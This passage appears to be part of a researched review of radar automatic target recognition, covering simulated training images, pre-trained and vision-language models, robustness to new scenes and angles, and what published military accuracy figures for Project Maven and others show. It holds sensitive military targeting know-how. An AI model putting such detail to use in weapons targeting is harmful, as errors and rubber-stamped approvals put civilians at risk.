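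The first two rows favour the older recipes because they use the simulated ground brightness that worked best, which is close to the real average in MSTAR. With ground about a third as bright, the network with random shifts scored 25.53% instead of 43.06%. Randomisation improved accuracy by 7 points over the higher score and 25 points over the lower one. Its main benefit is that nobody has to guess how bright the simulated ground should be.

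Accuracy averaged 75.34% but varied widely between vehicles. The network recognised 96% of the 2S1 guns but only 59% of the BTR-60s and 48% of the BRDM-2s. The average may be slightly too high if Camus and colleagues compared versions of their method on the MSTAR test images, as developers often do with public datasets.

In a smaller test on five classes and SAMPLE's range of azimuths, their method scored 64.08% when trained on 386 simulated MOCEM images, the same number as SAMPLE offers for those classes, and 78.82% when trained on 2,215. The best of the older recipes scored 55.48% after training on SAMPLE's images with random shifts, although SAMPLE's exact 3D models gave the older recipes an advantage.

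*Synthetic aperture radar physics-based image randomization for identification training* (Clark and Zelnio, 2023) also uses randomisation, varying both target and background in physically realistic ways. Kim and colleagues randomise the brightness and spread of the ground's pixel values and add noise, but largely leave alone the brightest pixels, which mostly belong to the vehicle. They trained eight networks on SAMPLE's simulated images. On measured images, the networks scored between 36% and 79% without randomisation and between 88% and 95% with it.

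Scores without randomisation also varied widely between runs. A-ConvNet, a small network designed for radar images, averaged 55.7% over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 12 points. Two developers following the same procedure could easily get classifiers whose accuracy differed by 15 points, and without measured images neither could tell whose was better.

Jang and colleagues reached 97.40% on the same test with IRASNet, a network that learns to suppress the ground in its internal features. An ordinary ResNet18 trained on the same randomised images came close, at 96.29%. Removing the ground from the images before training, by contrast, lowered a ResNet's accuracy from 93.76% on complete measured images to 70.11% on images in which software had kept only the vehicle and its shadow. The software makes different errors on simulated and measured images, and it can remove parts of a real vehicle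 when the vehicle is not much brighter than the ground.

These high scores all come from SAMPLE, which has exact 3D models of its vehicles and covers a narrow range of azimuths. They show that randomisation can handle the remaining differences between simulated and real images when the vehicle model is accurate.

### Better simulators and rougher ground

The French team has since improved the simulated images themselves. In the 2025 comparison, Camus and colleagues ran the MOCEM and Salsa simulators on the same downloaded 3D models and materials, then trained the same kind of network on each set of images. Accuracy on the standard MSTAR test was 80.58% with MOCEM and 86.35% with Salsa. Training on both sets together gave 87.91%, perhaps because the two simulators make different errors.

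The network trained on both sets labelled 20.4% of the T-72 images "T-62". Counting the two tanks as one class would raise the accuracy to 92.14%.

Camus, Monteux and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models*, then used Salsa to study the ground under the vehicle. Many of a vehicle's strongest echoes bounce off both its side and the ground in front of it. Salsa can leave out these double bounces or calculate them for either perfectly flat or rough ground.

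| Ground in the simulated training images | Accuracy on MSTAR |
|---|---|
| No reflections between vehicle and ground | 77.93% |
| Perfectly flat ground | 79.43% |
| Nine rough surfaces, each used alone | 82.34% to 86.42% |
| All nine surfaces, chosen at random for each image | 86.5% |
| All nine surfaces, average of five networks | 87% |

Flat ground helps so little because it acts as a mirror and makes the double bounces too strong and too narrow. A standard formula gives the share of the wave's power that a rough surface still reflects like a mirror:

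exp(−(4πσ · sin θ/λ)²)

Here σ is the typical height of the bumps (their standard deviation) and θ is the depression angle. At 16° and MSTAR's wavelength, the share is about 82% for bumps of 0.4 centimetres, as on tarmac, and about 17% for bumps of 1.2 centimetres, as on bare soil. Bare soil gave the best result of the nine surfaces, but bump height alone doesn't explain the results, since the worst surface had bumps of 1 centimetre spread over longer, gentler waves.

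Finding the best single surface required testing on MSTAR, whose vehicles probably all stood on similar ground. The 86.5% result for randomly chosen surfaces is therefore more useful, because it matches the best single surface without requiring that choice.

Salsa made the experiment practical by generating 21,600 images in less than 10 minutes on one graphics card, compared with two weeks on two computers for MOCEM in 2022. Accuracy stayed about the same whether each ray covered a square millimetre or a square centimetre of the vehicle, but fell to 41.55% when each ray covered a square about 32 centimetres wide.

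### What each result took for granted

The table lists the main results for networks trained only on simulated images and tested on measured ones. All but the last row use ten classes.

| Study and method | Accuracy | What the test assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Inkawhich and colleagues, plain network | 63.84% | SAMPLE: exact 3D models, aligned images, azimuths of 10° to 80° |
| The same, best single network | 91.09% | As above |
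| The same, several networks combined | over 95% | As above |
| Kim and colleagues, eight networks with randomisation | 88% to 95% | SAMPLE: exact 3D models, azimuths of 10° to 80° |
| Jang and colleagues, IRASNet | 97.40% | As above |
| Camus and colleagues, 2022, best SAMPLE recipe | 47.87% | Altered SAMPLE: no alignment, some vehicles without an exact model |
| The same, best of ten recipes with random shifts | 66.06% | As above |
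| The same, plain network on MOCEM images | 23.52% | Downloaded 3D models, all azimuths, ground brightness close to the real value |
| The same, best SAMPLE recipe | 20.34% | As above |
| The same, adversarial training with random shifts | 54.48% | As above |
| The same, with full randomisation | 75.34% | Downloaded 3D models, all azimuths, known radar, unknown ground |
| Camus and colleagues, 2025, MOCEM | 80.58% | As above |
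| The same, Salsa | 86.35% | As above |
| The same, both simulators | 87.91% | As above |
| Camus and colleagues, 2026, Salsa without ground reflections | 77.93% | As above |
| The same, varied ground surfaces | 87% | As above |
| Raeker, Hill and colleagues, in *Improving SAR ATR Using Synthetic Data via Transfer Learning* | 64.4% | SAMPLE's simulated images, only the five classes shared with MSTAR, narrow azimuths |

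With ordinary 3D models, the best accuracy rose from about 54% to 88% in three years. These tests covered only open ground and a depression angle within 3° of the simulated ones, and every test vehicle was in the library. The French team plans to add turned turrets, removable equipment, trees and bushes to its simulations. Zhou and colleagues still list the gap between simulated and measured data among the field's unsolved problems.

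A blind test outside the public data supports the French figures. Camus and colleagues report in the 2025 paper that they got similar results on another set of measured images, with different vehicles, a different radar and different angles. The people who made the simulations and trained the networks had never seen these images, so they could not have tuned their method to them. The paper gives no accuracy figure for this test.

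### Compared with measured training images

An accuracy of 87% is well below the 99% that networks reach after training on measured images of the same vehicles on the same ground. For a fairer comparison, Camus and colleagues (2022) trained a simple network on measured images of one T-72 and tested it on the others. Its accuracy was 71.59%, against 93.44% on the tank it was trained on. For the BMP-2, accuracy fell from 80.45% to 67.65%. Their own network, trained only on MOCEM images, scored 77.22% on the T-72s and 80.16% on the BMP-2s.

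This suggests that good simulations can be as useful for training as measured images of a different vehicle of the same type. The evidence is weak because the network trained on measured images was an early design. The multi-task network described earlier did much better on unfamiliar BMP-2s and T-72s, although it only had to distinguish four types.

Developers can also train on both simulated and measured images. Raeker and colleagues trained a network on SAMPLE's simulated images and got 64.4% accuracy on measured MSTAR images of the shared classes. Training on about 45 measured images alone gave 77.2%, and training on the simulated images first and then on those measured images gave 90.6%. The measured training images came from the same flights as the test images, so they were unusually good examples, and a few images from another place would probably help less.

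Camus and colleagues, by contrast, think their 2025 results show that measured images are more useful for correcting the simulation and checking the finished classifier than for training it. Fifty independent measured images would easily distinguish a classifier that is right 90% of the time from one that is right 20% of the time, the failure that went unnoticed during training in 2022. Measuring accuracy to within two percentage points either way, precisely enough to compare one simulated ground surface with another, would take about 1,200 images.

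## Do larger models and robustness training close the gaps?

Besides simulating missing images, researchers try to get more out of existing ones by pre-training a large network on unlabelled radar images or by training a network to rely on the vehicle instead of the ground. On ATRNet-STAR, pre-training greatly improves accuracy under matched conditions and on a new band or polarisation, but it helps little with new scenes and angles. Training a network to rely on the vehicle helps in new scenes but does almost nothing for new depression angles.

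### Learning from unlabelled images

Labelled radar chips are scarce because somebody has to know which vehicle stood where. Unlabelled images are easier to get, and masked image modelling is a common way to use them. Software divides an image into small squares and hides most of them, and the network learns to fill them in from the visible ones. This needs no labels because the hidden squares are the correct answers. Engineers then attach a small classifier to the network and train it on labelled chips.

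The simplest version asks the network to predict the brightness of each hidden pixel. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *SARATR-X-v2*, explain why this works badly on radar images. Speckle multiplies the true echo strength s by a random factor n that averages 1, so the recorded pixel is x = s · n. Suppose the network predicts s perfectly. Its average squared error, in the standard model of speckle, is still

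s²/L

where L is the number of independent measurements averaged to make the image. With a single measurement, the typical error is as large as the signal. Training then keeps adjusting the network in response to a random pattern that has nothing to do with the vehicle.

SARATR-X avoids much of this problem by predicting gradients, which describe how brightness changes between neighbouring areas. It learned from about 180,000 unlabelled radar images, none of them from ATRNet-STAR. Its network design, HiViT, is a transformer, which relates every part of an image to every other part.

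### SARATR-X compared with ConvNeXt

Liu and colleagues tested both networks on every ATRNet-STAR setting. They also tested HiViT without the radar pre-training, which helps separate the effect of the pre-training from that of HiViT's design.

| Test | ConvNeXt | HiViT | SARATR-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched, 40 types (SOC-40) | 96.0% | 86.8% | 96.4% |
| Matched, 50 types (SOC-50) | 81.6% | 68.0% | 85.2% |
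| New scenes | 16.5% | 15.8% | 19.5% |
| New depression angles | 43.1% | 31.4% | 39.9% |
| New azimuths | 21.1% | 22.8% | 26.4% |
| X band to Ku band | 88.4% | 70.7% | 89.2% |
| Ku band to X band | 84.6% | 78.4% | 89.1% |
| HH to the other polarisations | 83.1% | 67.1% | 84.6% |

Radar pre-training removed 73% of HiViT's errors on SOC-40, and between half and two-thirds when the band or polarisation changed. It removed only 12% of the errors at new depression angles, 5% at new azimuths and 4% in new scenes. SARATR-X scored higher than HiViT on every test, but its advantage was largest where HiViT already did fairly well.

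ConvNeXt beats SARATR-X at all three new depression angles. Its lead is five percentage points at 30° and less than one at 60°, where both networks mislabel about four chips in five. SARATR-X does better in new scenes overall, but in woodland it scores 2.7%, about what random guessing among 40 types would give.

Its five-point lead at new azimuths may come from the transformer design. The plain transformer ViT was the weakest of the ten networks on SOC-40, at 76.4%, but scored highest at new azimuths, at 29.0%. Liu and colleagues kept some of the transformers' early layers fixed during training, because adjusting every layer led to overfitting. Fixing those layers could also have helped at new azimuths, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

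The results for detection are more uneven. SARATR-X had the highest average precision of six methods under matched conditions (95.5%) but the lowest in new scenes (20.4%), while Faster R-CNN fell from 88.3% to 35.5%. When the radar band changed from X to Ku, SARATR-X scored 87.5% and the next best detector scored 75.1%.

### More reliance on the ground

Shaya repeated the masking controls with SARATR-X, adjusting the whole network during training and enlarging the chips to the size it expects.

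| What the network receives | SARATR-X | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|
| MSTAR, whole chip | 99.1% | 99.1% |
| MSTAR, ground only | 79.2% | 73.3% |
| SOC-40, whole chip | 91.3% | 90.8% |
| SOC-40, ground only | 67.5% | 63.3% |
| New scenes, whole chip | 16.8% | 22.8% |
| New scenes, vehicle's square only | 26.1% | 30.8% |
| New scenes, ground only | 6.0% | 6.9% |

With the vehicle removed from the chips, SARATR-X was four to six points more accurate than ConvNeXt on both datasets, in every training run. This difference barely appears in the whole-chip scores.

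Shaya suggests that training a network to fill in hidden patches teaches it to model terrain and clutter texture, which separates the classes within one collection but fails in another. Shaya did not test this, but it is plausible because the median vehicle box covers about 12% of an ATRNet-STAR chip, so most of the hidden patches in such images show ground.

The difference on MSTAR may also arise because the SARATR-X pre-training collection included MSTAR's training images, so the network had already learned from that particular grass. This can't explain the difference on ATRNet-STAR, which was not in the collection.

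On new scenes, SARATR-X led ConvNeXt by three points in Liu and colleagues' study but trailed it by six in Shaya's. Shaya attributes the reversal to the training recipe and draws no conclusion about which network is better. One difference between the recipes is whether the early layers were fixed or adjusted. In both studies, SARATR-X lost more than 70 points when the scene changed, and Shaya's version scored only 26.1% when the ground was hidden. The radar pre-training therefore did not give it a noticeably better representation of the vehicle. The evidence comes from one pre-trained model and one way of fine-tuning it, without a search for better settings.

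### Newer pre-trained models

SARATR-X-v2 was trained on about 320,000 images from 17 datasets. It predicts a map of local contrast instead of pixels. The contrast at each point is the logarithm of the ratio between the average brightness on one side and the average on the other. Speckle largely averages out within each side, and overall brightness cancels in the ratio. The map combines this measure at five sizes, up to 35 by 35 pixels, with a finer measure based on each pixel's eight neighbours. Training sets the weight of each size, and about 90% of the weight went to the largest.

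When Li and colleagues added artificial speckle to images, these maps changed about 100 times less than the pixels did. They also pre-trained a network with each of eight possible training targets, and those that changed less under speckle generally gave more accurate classifiers (rank correlation −0.93).

On SOC-50, SARATR-X-v2 scored 98.4%, against 85.2% for SARATR-X and 81.6% for ConvNeXt. Only a simple final classifier used the labels, and the rest of the network stayed fixed. The improvement is large, but the test conditions matched the training conditions. The pre-training data included 68,091 ATRNet-STAR images, the same number as in the SOC-40 training set, so the network had already learned from the same vehicles in the same places. Li and colleagues removed the test images, but a random split probably leaves other polarisations of the same views in the pre-training data.

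The overlap would also spoil a test on new scenes, because a random 70% of ATRNet-STAR includes urban, factory and woodland images at every depression angle. To measure how well SARATR-X-v2 performs on an unfamiliar scene, a researcher would have to pre-train it again without that scene.

The new contrast target also raised accuracy on MSTAR from 71.7% to 93.4% with one labelled chip per class, a large gain that is hard to interpret. A single chip shows a vehicle from one side only, so the pre-trained network must already group together chips of the same vehicle taken from different directions. It may have learned how each vehicle's appearance changes as it turns, since MSTAR's images are closely spaced in azimuth, or it may have grouped the chips partly by the ground around the vehicle. A control using only the ground would show how much each contributes.

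Li and colleagues say their evidence does not establish robustness to changes in sensor or resolution, or to geometric distortion. They examine only one changed condition, artificial speckle, and measure its effect on the prediction target, not on the finished classifier's accuracy.

*FM4SAR-Bench 1.0* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares a much wider range of models, 116 in all, without running them. A language model scored most of the criteria based on the original papers, and human reviewers checked its scores. The performance rating covers the number of tasks reported, the quality of the comparisons, reproducibility, and how well the model transfers to new tasks with few or no labelled examples. It does not cover accuracy at a new angle or in a new scene. Models also earn points for size, with the top level going to those with more than 10 billion parameters, so the ratings cannot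 show whether larger models are more robust.

Chen and colleagues also warn that radar benchmarks and pre-training collections often contain the same images, because so few public datasets exist. The problem therefore extends well beyond SARATR-X-v2.

### Models that answer in words

A vision-language model can respond to an image in text, so an analyst could in principle ask it questions. In *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition*, Ramirez, Overman and colleagues (2026) adapted LLaVA-NeXT, which has more than seven billion parameters, compared with at most 89 million for the SARATR-X family. They kept the original parameters fixed and trained 4.2 million added ones on 3,112 MSTAR chips at a depression angle of 17°. They tested on 2,778 chips at 15°, covering the ten vehicles and SLICY.

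The best saved version of the model scored 98.2%, but Ramirez and colleagues chose it by its score on the test images and warn that such a choice may not hold up on new data. The five versions saved after the first pass through the training data averaged 95.8%. Much smaller networks score about 99% on the ordinary ten-class test. Ramirez and colleagues did not test the model under changed conditions, so the experiment does not show whether its size or general knowledge helps there.

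The errors suggest that the model, too, learned something besides the vehicles. It mostly confused the BMP-2, which runs on tracks, with the BTR-70, which has wheels, even though the BTR-70 is more like the BTR-60, another wheeled carrier. The BMP-2 and BTR-70 were the only two vehicles whose image files Ramirez and colleagues had converted themselves. They suspect that the model learned the traces of file compression or some other difference between the collections. The files seem the more likely cause, because the BTR-60 and BTR-70 were imaged in the same 1995 collection.

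The last saved version also gave names of vehicles that don't exist, such as "D-214" and "DMP-28". In a second experiment, the model learned to write a short description of each vehicle and averaged 97.7% over three runs. Its wrong answers were usually complete, correct descriptions of another vehicle. When Ramirez and colleagues asked whether a vehicle had wheels or tracks, the model almost always repeated a caption it had learned, so an analyst could not use the description as a second check on the name.

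In *SARVLM*, Ma, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a vision-language model on about 280,000 radar images with 1.4 million captions, most of them built from templates and class names. They combined several models to improve results across scenes, but they divided ATRNet-STAR in the same way as SOC-40, so the training set already contained every scene. MSTAR and ATRNet-STAR also supplied both training and test images. Shaya also tried two vision-language models, CLIP and SARCLIP, without adjusting their image networks. In early tests on MSTAR, they did far worse than networks trained for the task.

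### Outlining the vehicle and modelling its echoes

HDANet and LDSF are designed for robustness. HDANet learns to outline the vehicle, and LDSF links the vehicle's scattering centres in a graph. Both score within a point of VGG16 on SOC-40, so comparing the three shows which changes in operating conditions each design helps with.

| Test | VGG16 | HDANet | LDSF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched (SOC-40) | 88.8% | 89.1% | 88.2% |
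| New scenes | 21.6% | 33.6% | 29.7% |
| New depression angles | 33.2% | 32.9% | 28.3% |
| New azimuths | 15.7% | 16.4% | 22.5% |
| X band to Ku band | 78.8% | 79.5% | 60.9% |
| Ku band to X band | 74.5% | 79.8% | 64.2% |
| HH to the other polarisations | 72.5% | 63.1% | 55.1% |

HDANet gains 12 points in new scenes, where its 33.6% is the best official result, but almost nothing at new angles. This fits what outlining can do, since an outline helps the network locate the vehicle, though even a perfect one does not help it recognize unfamiliar echoes.

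HDANet also has a modified attention mechanism, the part of a network that weights some image regions more than others, so the outlining may not account for all of the gain. Shaya's ConvNeXt came close to HDANet's score with the ground blanked out of its images, but that experiment used the labelled position of each vehicle in the test images. HDANet receives the whole chip and has to find the vehicle itself, which makes its result more useful in practice, though it still mislabels two chips in three in new scenes.

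HDANet lost more than VGG16 when the polarisation changed, perhaps because it lacked pre-trained starting weights.

Results from detectors give some indirect support for teaching a network where the vehicle is, because detectors' training labels include a box around each vehicle. In woodland, Faster R-CNN had an average precision of 30.7%, while ConvNeXt classified 4.2% of chips correctly. The two scores measure different things, but Liu and colleagues also conclude that detection separates vehicles from clutter better than classification does. DiffDet4SAR, a detector that starts with random boxes and moves them step by step towards the vehicles, had the highest average precision in new scenes (37.2%) and at new azimuths (28.7%), but it led Faster R-CNN by less than two points in both cases.

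LDSF scores eight points higher than VGG16 in new scenes and seven points higher at new azimuths. It describes a vehicle by its strong reflectors, which leaves out most of the weak echoes from open ground and may explain the gain in new scenes. It scores five points lower than VGG16 at new depression angles, where the reflectors change.

As noted earlier, how much accuracy LDSF loses on a new band or polarisation is in dispute. If the figures in *SAR-GTR* are right, LDSF does about as well as VGG16 or better on all three of these tests.

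Liu and colleagues describe other methods that add scattering centres to a network's learned features, use the scattering-centre model to set the network's starting weights, or use the centres to direct its attention. Most research on radar classifiers still relies on MSTAR, which does not allow testing on new scenes.

Liu and colleagues conclude that they have not found a good method for handling changes of scene or angle. None of their ten classifiers uses both SARATR-X's pre-training and HDANet's outlining, so their results can't show whether the gains on a new band and in new scenes would combine.

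### Penalising the use of the ground

Dong and colleagues try to remove the ground's influence without outlining the vehicle. They treat the background as a confounder, something that affects the answer without being part of its true cause, and borrow a formula from the statistics of cause and effect:

P(Y | do(X_f)) = Σᵢ P(Y | X_f, Fᵢ) · P(Fᵢ)

Here Y is the class, X_f is the vehicle's features, and the Fᵢ are groups of features from the network, each of which mixes vehicle and ground. "Do" means setting the vehicle's features directly, so that they no longer vary with the background. In practice, a second network gives less weight to features of the ground, and the training loss also includes the classifier's errors on the reweighted features. A developer can add this to an existing network without redesigning it.

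The formula is meant to average over the backgrounds on which a vehicle might appear, but MSTAR usually shows each vehicle on a single patch of ground, so the training data contain little background variation to average over. The groups of features do not replace images from different places. Training on class labels alone also does little to make the second network ignore the ground, because on MSTAR the ground helps predict the label.

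The correction helped VGG16 with most of the unfamiliar T-72s described earlier, but whether it helps in a new scene is unknown. MSTAR cannot be used to test this because its scenes are open grass, and Liu and colleagues did not include the method in their ATRNet-STAR comparison.

Replacing the ground in the training images would supply the missing variation more directly. Geng and colleagues did this on MSTAR. Shaya proposes comparing it with dimming the background in steps and with penalising a network for attending to anything outside the vehicle's box. The comparison, which Shaya has not yet run, would measure how much accuracy each method retains when the scene changes.

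## What do the test results show about performance in the field?

Three published accuracy figures for target recognition outside the benchmarks are far below the 99% that networks reach on MSTAR: about 25% in a US Air Force test, about 60% for the Pentagon's Project Maven, and less than half of targets for a Ukrainian drone maker. Journalists reported these figures with little information about how they were measured, and each seems to measure something different.

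### The Air Force's 25%

The first figure comes from Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, then the US Air Force's assistant deputy chief of staff for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance. Defense One first reported it in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Radar Sweep* news digest picked up the story on 13 December 2021.

Simpson described an experimental program that first received data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, then from another sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly overhead. He said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" on the second sensor's data but reported 90% confidence. He blamed the training data, not the algorithm.

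The change, which Defense One called a "subtle tweak", altered the sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles at once, so the test cannot show which of the three caused the loss in accuracy. A large loss is unsurprising because a near-vertical view is steeper than any in MSTAR or ATRNet-STAR.

The article does not name the program or the sensors, give the number of images or the score under the original conditions, or say what counted as a correct answer. If the program only had to decide whether a missile was present, tossing a coin could have done better than 25%. If it had to choose among 20 types of missile, 25% would be five times the score expected from random guessing.

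In March 2026, Air Force Times repeated the figure as accuracy "in real conditions", but Simpson's account describes a test of an experimental program on data from a second sensor, not a field trial.

The 90% confidence is less strange than it sounds. Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff, in *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*, a US Army War College paper, explain that a network usually computes its confidence with the softmax function,

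p₁ = exp(z₁) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_n)]

where z₁ to z_n are the network's raw scores for the n classes. Raw scores of 4, 1 and 0 for three classes give the first class a confidence of 94%. Scores of −6, −9 and −10 give exactly the same 94%, because only the differences matter. The function measures how much better one known class fits than the others, so an object that fits none of them well can still get a confident label. Simpson's program may have worked differently, but this is how a typical classifier can be confident and wrong.

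### Project Maven's 60%

Project Maven began in 2017 to find objects in drone video with software. Its image-recognition models now feed the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform built by Palantir. According to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of a 2024 Bloomberg report, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time in tests, compared with 84% for human analysts working with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps.

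Air Force Times, which credits the figures to Pentagon data, adds that Maven's accuracy falls below 30% in adverse conditions such as bad weather or poor visibility. The other summary reports that the training data came mostly from deserts and that the success rate drops in other terrain. Fog hides a vehicle from analysts as well as from software, but unfamiliar terrain probably reduces the software's accuracy more than the analysts'. Neither account gives the analysts' accuracy in bad conditions, so the gap between people and software there is unknown.

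Neither account specifies the sensor, the number of images, or whether the analysts and the software saw the same images. It is also unclear whether 60% is the share of real objects that Maven found or the share of its labels that were right. If an area holds 100 vehicles and the software marks 150 objects, 60 of them vehicles, it has found 60% of the vehicles, but only 40% of its marks are right.

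*How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book on Project Maven, reports that more than half of the software's detections were incorrect in its first deployment, in Somalia. That figure does not measure how many people and vehicles the software missed.

CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition* describes exercises in which the 18th Airborne Corps practised finding and firing on targets. These exercises also served as operational tests of Maven. It is unclear from the public accounts of the 60% figure whether it came from one of them.

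Maven has since spread to every US combatant command, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026). The numbers officials have released in that time mostly describe output. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days of the war, in which commanders used Maven to choose targets. A count of strikes does not show how often the software identified objects correctly. Kraus notes that the project has been exempt from public information requests for years, which makes its accuracy hard for outsiders to check. The Brennan Center's *Business of Military AI* concludes that many claims about the effectiveness of such technology remain untested.

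### A Ukrainian drone maker's "less than half"

The third figure seems to have first appeared in the same Air Force Times article of March 2026. Ihor Matviyuk directs Aero Center, a Ukrainian company that builds semi-autonomous drones and uses them at the front. He said that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets" because they are camouflaged.

This is one company director's estimate, given without the number of targets, the period or a description of the camera. The word "capture" is also ambiguous. Many Ukrainian drones have software for the last part of the flight. The Kyiv Independent explains that the pilot picks an object on the screen and the drone heads for it. This software has to track the object but doesn't have to identify it. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes other drones with onboard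 software that identifies equipment and locks on from up to 2 kilometres away. The half of targets not captured in Matviyuk's estimate could therefore be ones that the software failed to detect, follow or identify.

Matviyuk added that autonomous targeting works well in large offensives, where targets are not camouflaged, but gave no accuracy figure for those conditions. Without one, nobody can calculate how much camouflage reduces accuracy.

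US experience with drones is mixed too. In the interview *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says automatic target recognition "has not been successful" on the autonomous drones the US is developing. Software trained on images of Chinese ships could sometimes recognise a destroyer. Manson also blames late deliveries, disputes between offices and the difficulty of fitting the software to many kinds of drone, so the setback does not reflect accuracy alone.

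### Why the field can be easier than a benchmark

A benchmark for changed conditions deliberately leaves those conditions out of training, whereas a military user would try to include them. An air force that expected to look down steeply would collect steep images, but the depression test on ATRNet-STAR trains only on images taken at 15°. That choice accounts for much of the fall in accuracy to 21% at 60° in Liu and colleagues' results. Collecting such images helps only with the vehicles they cover, since Shaya's partial libraries made the missing vehicles harder to recognise.

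Field systems can also look more than once. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, US Central Command's version of Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024. How much this helps depends on why the errors happen. Suppose software must choose between two vehicle types, each look gives the right answer 60% of the time, and errors are independent between looks. The majority answer is then right 65% of the time with three looks and 68% with five. If each look is right only 25% of the time, the majority answer from three looks is right 16% of the time.

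Voting among many vehicle types works better when the wrong votes are scattered across types, because the right type can then win with few votes. But looks from the same sensor often share a cause of error, such as a camouflage net or a gap in the library, while looks from different kinds of sensor are more likely to fail for different reasons.

Retraining is another advantage. Manson says that Maven's algorithms were not adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks when Russia invaded in February 2022. US staff gathered more satellite images and asked companies to retrain the algorithms overnight, and the software began to find the tanks heading for Kyiv. Kraus reports that the 18th Airborne Corps later used Maven to help pass Ukraine as many as 267 possible targets in one day. This suggests that retraining made the software useful, but the count does not measure its accuracy.

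Wise and colleagues built their radar problem set around this kind of learning. The software starts with 72 chips of a single T-72 and 72 chips of plain background. It then goes through ten "missions" of 120 chips each, in which the targets, clutter and look-alike objects change. After classifying each chip as containing a target or not, it receives the correct answer, as if an analyst had checked the image, and can adjust before the next chip.

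Wise and colleagues acknowledge that the feedback in this first version is perfect, while real analysts make mistakes. If analysts check only the objects that the software marks, their feedback also leaves out the ones it missed. Lowrance and colleagues therefore want analysts to search some of the raw images without cues from the software and add what they find to the training set.

### What analysts add

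Soldiers are supposed to confirm what Maven finds before anyone fires. The published accuracy figures, 60% for Maven and 84% for analysts, show roughly how much this could help, if both figures describe the same images. An analyst who accepted every label would be right 60% of the time. If the analyst's mistakes were unrelated to Maven's, both would be wrong on only about 6% of objects, so a perfect way of settling disagreements would reach about 94%. The actual result depends on how carefully people check.

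Kraus quotes an officer who described rapidly agreeing with the algorithm as "Accept. Accept. Accept." Klare cites similar worries that approval could become a formality. Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that critics at a Washington hearing warned that targeting may outpace human checks.

To save analysts' time, Lowrance and colleagues propose that the software pass its high-confidence detections to the next stage and send the doubtful ones to an analyst. A person would still authorise every strike. The rule works only if confidence falls when accuracy does. It would have failed with Simpson's program, which had 90% confidence and 25% accuracy, because most of the errors would probably have skipped the analyst's check. Shaya's proposed angle-gap rule avoids this problem because it uses the sensor's position instead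 of the network's confidence.

Human review also fails when the analyst relies on the same faulty information as the software. On 28 February 2026, a US missile hit a girls' elementary school in Minab, Iran. According to a preliminary military assessment reported by Klare, US intelligence maps did not show that the building, once part of a military base, had become a school. It is unclear whether AI played any role, and better vehicle recognition would not have corrected the map.

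### Why the field can be harder

In the field, the detector's errors count as well as the classifier's. If a detector finds 80% of the vehicles and the classifier names 90% of those correctly, the system names 72% of all the vehicles correctly.

Most objects that a detector marks may not be targets. The detector that Wise and colleagues ran over 100 background scenes passed nearly 12 false candidates per scene. If one scene in ten also holds a target, and the next stage accepts 90% of targets and 5% of other objects, ten scenes give an average of 0.9 correct alarms and 5.8 false ones. Only 13% of the alarms would then be right. In eight of the ten missions that Wise and colleagues defined, 40% of the chips show targets. At that share, 92% of the same stage's alarms would be right.

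A system that performs well in a tank park could produce mostly false alarms when it searches a large area with few targets, and a forced-choice score would not show this.

An enemy also has reason to seek out conditions in which the classifier fails. A benchmark's woodland images show civilian vehicles that nobody was trying to hide, whereas a tank crew can choose the woods, add a camouflage net and wait for bad weather. Lowrance and colleagues give the example of a classifier trained on exposed targets in summer that must then identify partly concealed ones in winter. Zhou and colleagues list electronic jamming and adversarial perturbations (small deliberate changes to an image that cause a wrong label) among the things a radar system must withstand, but the usual tests for changed conditions include neither.

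### Do the losses from separate conditions add up?

Most tests change one condition, but several change at once in the field. A commander who has separate figures for a new angle and a new place might make a simple estimate of their combined effect by subtracting both losses from the original accuracy, multiplying the original accuracy by the share that remains after each change, or assuming that only the worse change matters.

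| Rule | Invented example: 99% normally, 94% and 89% after each change | ConvNeXt on ATRNet-STAR: 96.0% normally, 43.1% at new depression angles, 16.5% in new scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract both losses | 84% | −36.4% |
| Multiply the remaining shares | 84.5% | 7.4% |
| Count only the worse change | 89% | 16.5% |

The first two rules agree when the losses are small. When the losses are large, subtraction gives an impossible answer, and the other two rules give answers that differ by more than a factor of two.

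There is little radar evidence on which rule is right. The multi-task network described earlier did worse on an unfamiliar T-72 at a new angle than any of the three rules predicts, but that result comes from one tank. Kim and colleagues also tested networks on a new depression angle and a different T-72 together, but they did not test the two changes separately, so their results cannot show how the losses combine.

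The largest experiment, by Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, compared 26 methods on ordinary images and trained more than 100,000 models. It covered three kinds of shift. In the first, the training images contain a false clue that the test images lack, such as a colour that almost always goes with one shape. In the second, some kinds of image are rare in training but common in the test. In the third, some kinds are missing from training altogether.

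Accuracy was usually lower when shifts occurred together. Of the three shifts, the false clue reduced accuracy most, and adding the others to it caused almost no further loss, which fits the rule of counting only the worse shift. But rare and missing kinds of image did more harm together than separately. The comparison rests mainly on two datasets, one of simple drawn shapes and one of celebrities' faces, so its numbers cannot be applied to radar.

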